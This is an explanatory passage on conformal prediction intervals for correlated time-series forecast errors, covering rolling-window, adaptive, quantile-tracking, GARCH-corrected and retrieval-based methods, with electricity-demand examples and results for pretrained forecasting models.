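Correlation between errors often does little harm to average coverage, as long as the calibration set is large and the error distribution stays the same. Correlated errors still give an estimate of the share that exceeds a given size, but an accurate estimate requires more of them, as with any average of correlated values.

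Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) give this a theoretical basis in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*. They prove that for stationary series, the coverage of split conformal intervals approaches the nominal level as the fitting and calibration sets grow, if the fitted model approaches the true one. This can hold even with long memory, when correlation fades so slowly that the autocorrelations have an infinite sum, but coverage may then converge more slowly.

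They simulated four kinds of series, including independent values, an AR(1) process and a long-memory process. With between 128 and 4,096 calibration observations, the average coverage of nominal 90% intervals was always within one percentage point of 90%. They also applied the method to day-ahead forecasts of electricity load, whose errors have long memory, and reported coverage close to the nominal level.

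The theory covers a single split of a stationary series. Electricity demand doesn't stay stationary, because people buy heat pumps, electric cars and rooftop solar panels. Old errors gradually become less relevant, so *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) uses only the most recent out-of-sample errors at each horizon. A longer window gives a more precise estimate of the interval's width but relies on older errors.

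Halkiewicz shows that if the error distribution drifts steadily, the best window length is proportional to the two-thirds power of the record length. With eight times as much data, the window should be four times as long, and the bound on the coverage error falls by half. In practice, the forecaster tries different windows and chooses the one with the best Winkler score, which penalizes both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

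Halkiewicz tested 90% intervals on six series: US inflation, US unemployment, two share indices, an index of expected share-price volatility, and European electricity load. Coverage was within two percentage points of 90% for every series at horizons of one and five steps. At 22 steps, only three of the six stayed in that range, and coverage for unemployment fell to about 81%.

For the load series, the only one that concerns electricity, building intervals from recent errors instead of all past errors made little difference one step ahead. The intervals covered 90.3% of outcomes with recent errors and 89.1% with all past errors, and the Winkler scores differed by only 1% to 2%. Recent errors helped more with share prices, where calm and turbulent periods alternate. Across all series and horizons, they gave the better score in 31 of 36 comparisons.

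### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Instead of choosing which past errors to use, a forecaster can adjust the interval according to how well it has been doing. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference. The forecaster keeps a target miss rate, α_t, and updates it after each outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here α is the nominal miss rate, miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. The next interval is a conformal interval with a nominal level of 1 − α_(t+1).

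For an 80% interval, α is 0.2. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target miss rate by 0.04, so the next interval is built for 84% coverage. Each outcome inside the interval raises the target miss rate by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so the target stays level only when one outcome in five is a miss.

This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on exchangeability. Adding up the updates over T periods shows that

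average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γ × T)

The target can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At or below 0, the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so the target rises again. Above 1, it gives an empty interval, which always misses, so the target falls. With γ = 0.05 and a starting target of 0.2, coverage over 1,000 days must be between 79.5% and 81.6%, however the errors behave.

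(The rule in Halkiewicz's paper applies the same formula to the width of the interval, which would make it narrower after a miss. The poor results reported there for the adaptive method therefore say little about the original version.)

Quantile tracking, a closely related method, adjusts the interval's width directly. With a step size of 50 megawatts and an 80% interval, the forecaster adds 40 megawatts to each side after a miss and subtracts 10 after a hit.

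### Average coverage and coverage on each date

Useless intervals can meet a guarantee about average coverage over time. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval on four days out of five and an empty one on the fifth will have exactly 80% coverage. Adaptive methods produce much more sensible intervals, but their guarantee doesn't rule out long runs of misses followed by long runs of hits.

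Split conformal intervals have a similar weakness. Their average coverage can be correct, but their width is the same every day, so when errors are autocorrelated, a miss is more likely after a large error.

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found that coverage varied widely for the forecast intervals of three pretrained foundation models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. For bicycle rentals in Washington, nominal 80% intervals covered about 80% of outcomes overall but less than 60% over some runs of 100 forecasts. Errors were largest in summer, when cycling is most common.

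Their remedy applies the GARCH model, which banks use for loss limits, to the errors of the pretrained model:

1. Divide each past error by the uncertainty that the pretrained model gave for that forecast.
2. Fit a GARCH model to these rescaled errors and use it to forecast the typical size of the next one.
3. Multiply the pretrained model's uncertainty for the next forecast by the result.

A GARCH model responds to the size of an error, while quantile tracking responds only to whether the outcome was inside the interval. In the earlier example, a miss by one megawatt and a miss by 1,000 megawatts both add 40 megawatts to each side of the interval. Cho and Matteson prove that if volatility jumps by a large enough amount and the first error afterward is about the new typical size, the GARCH interval will be closer to the correct width at the next step than the quantile tracking interval.

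They tested the methods on four datasets, one of which is electricity demand in New York State. To measure local coverage, they calculated the coverage of every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and its typical distance from 80%. Even perfect intervals with independent misses would have a typical distance of about four percentage points, because coverage over 100 forecasts varies by chance. These are the results for electricity, one to four steps ahead, with the overall coverage followed by the typical distance in points:

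| Intervals | Chronos | Moirai | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 76.2%, 8.0 | 77.9%, 8.2 | 72.1%, 10.3 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 79.5%, 15.4 | 80.2%, 15.1 | 78.9%, 16.1 |
| Quantile tracking | 79.9%, 11.9 | 80.3%, 11.8 | 79.1%, 12.6 |
| GARCH correction | 80.0%, 5.7 | 79.9%, 5.2 | 79.1%, 4.8 |

Both adaptive methods brought overall coverage close to 80%, as they are guaranteed to do, but their local coverage was worse than that of the uncorrected intervals. The GARCH correction also achieved the right overall coverage, and its local coverage was not much worse than chance alone would produce. At 9 to 16 steps ahead, correction raised the coverage of TimesFM's intervals from 66% to 80%.

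The comparison depends partly on the step sizes. Cho and Matteson used γ = 0.005 for adaptive conformal inference, so a single miss changed the target miss rate by only 0.004. With larger steps, the intervals would adjust faster, but their width would be more erratic. Cho and Matteson tried several other values, but neither adaptive method consistently came close to the GARCH correction.

GARCH volatility forecasts return to the average level after a few steps, so the correction helps less at long horizons, particularly for 95% intervals, which also depend more on the assumed shape of the tails. Like bank loss limits, the correction reacts only after the first large error.

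### Neural networks with correlated errors

Before pretrained models became common, researchers tried to deal with correlation between errors while training the network. In 2021, Sun and colleagues used an approach much like the Cochrane-Orcutt procedure. They estimated the correlation between successive errors as an extra parameter, together with the network's weights.

This works only for someone who trains the network on the series being forecast. The user of a pretrained model normally does not change its weights, so more recent work corrects the forecasts after the model produces them. This correction works with any model, including one whose weights are secret.

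The two approaches also deal with different kinds of correlation. Sun and colleagues addressed errors that keep the same sign, such as demand forecasts that are too low all week. The GARCH correction addresses errors that stay large, whatever their sign. It doesn't change the point forecast, so if forecasts are too low all week, it widens the intervals but leaves them centred too low. A forecaster could first shift the forecast by a fraction of the last error, as in the 20-year example, and then correct the width.

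The most recent errors are also not always the most relevant. On the first hot day of the year, errors from last summer's heatwaves are probably more relevant to tomorrow's forecast than those from the mild week just past. In *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore search past data for the situations most similar to the current one and build a preliminary interval from the errors that followed. They treat forecasts that were too high separately from those that were too low, so the interval can extend further on one side. Similar situations may be few, and similarity may be a poor guide, so they then scale all the intervals by a single factor, chosen to give the target coverage on a calibration set. They report that the method reached the target coverage in every test on standard forecasting benchmarks.

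These corrections apply to one future value at a time. Correct intervals for each of the next 24 hours don't provide an interval for the day's total demand, because they don't show how errors in different hours are correlated. A forecaster who needs the total can apply conformal prediction to past errors in daily totals, which already reflect that correlation. The calibration set is then much smaller, because a year of hourly forecasts provides 8,760 errors for single hours but only 365 for daily totals and 52 for weekly ones.
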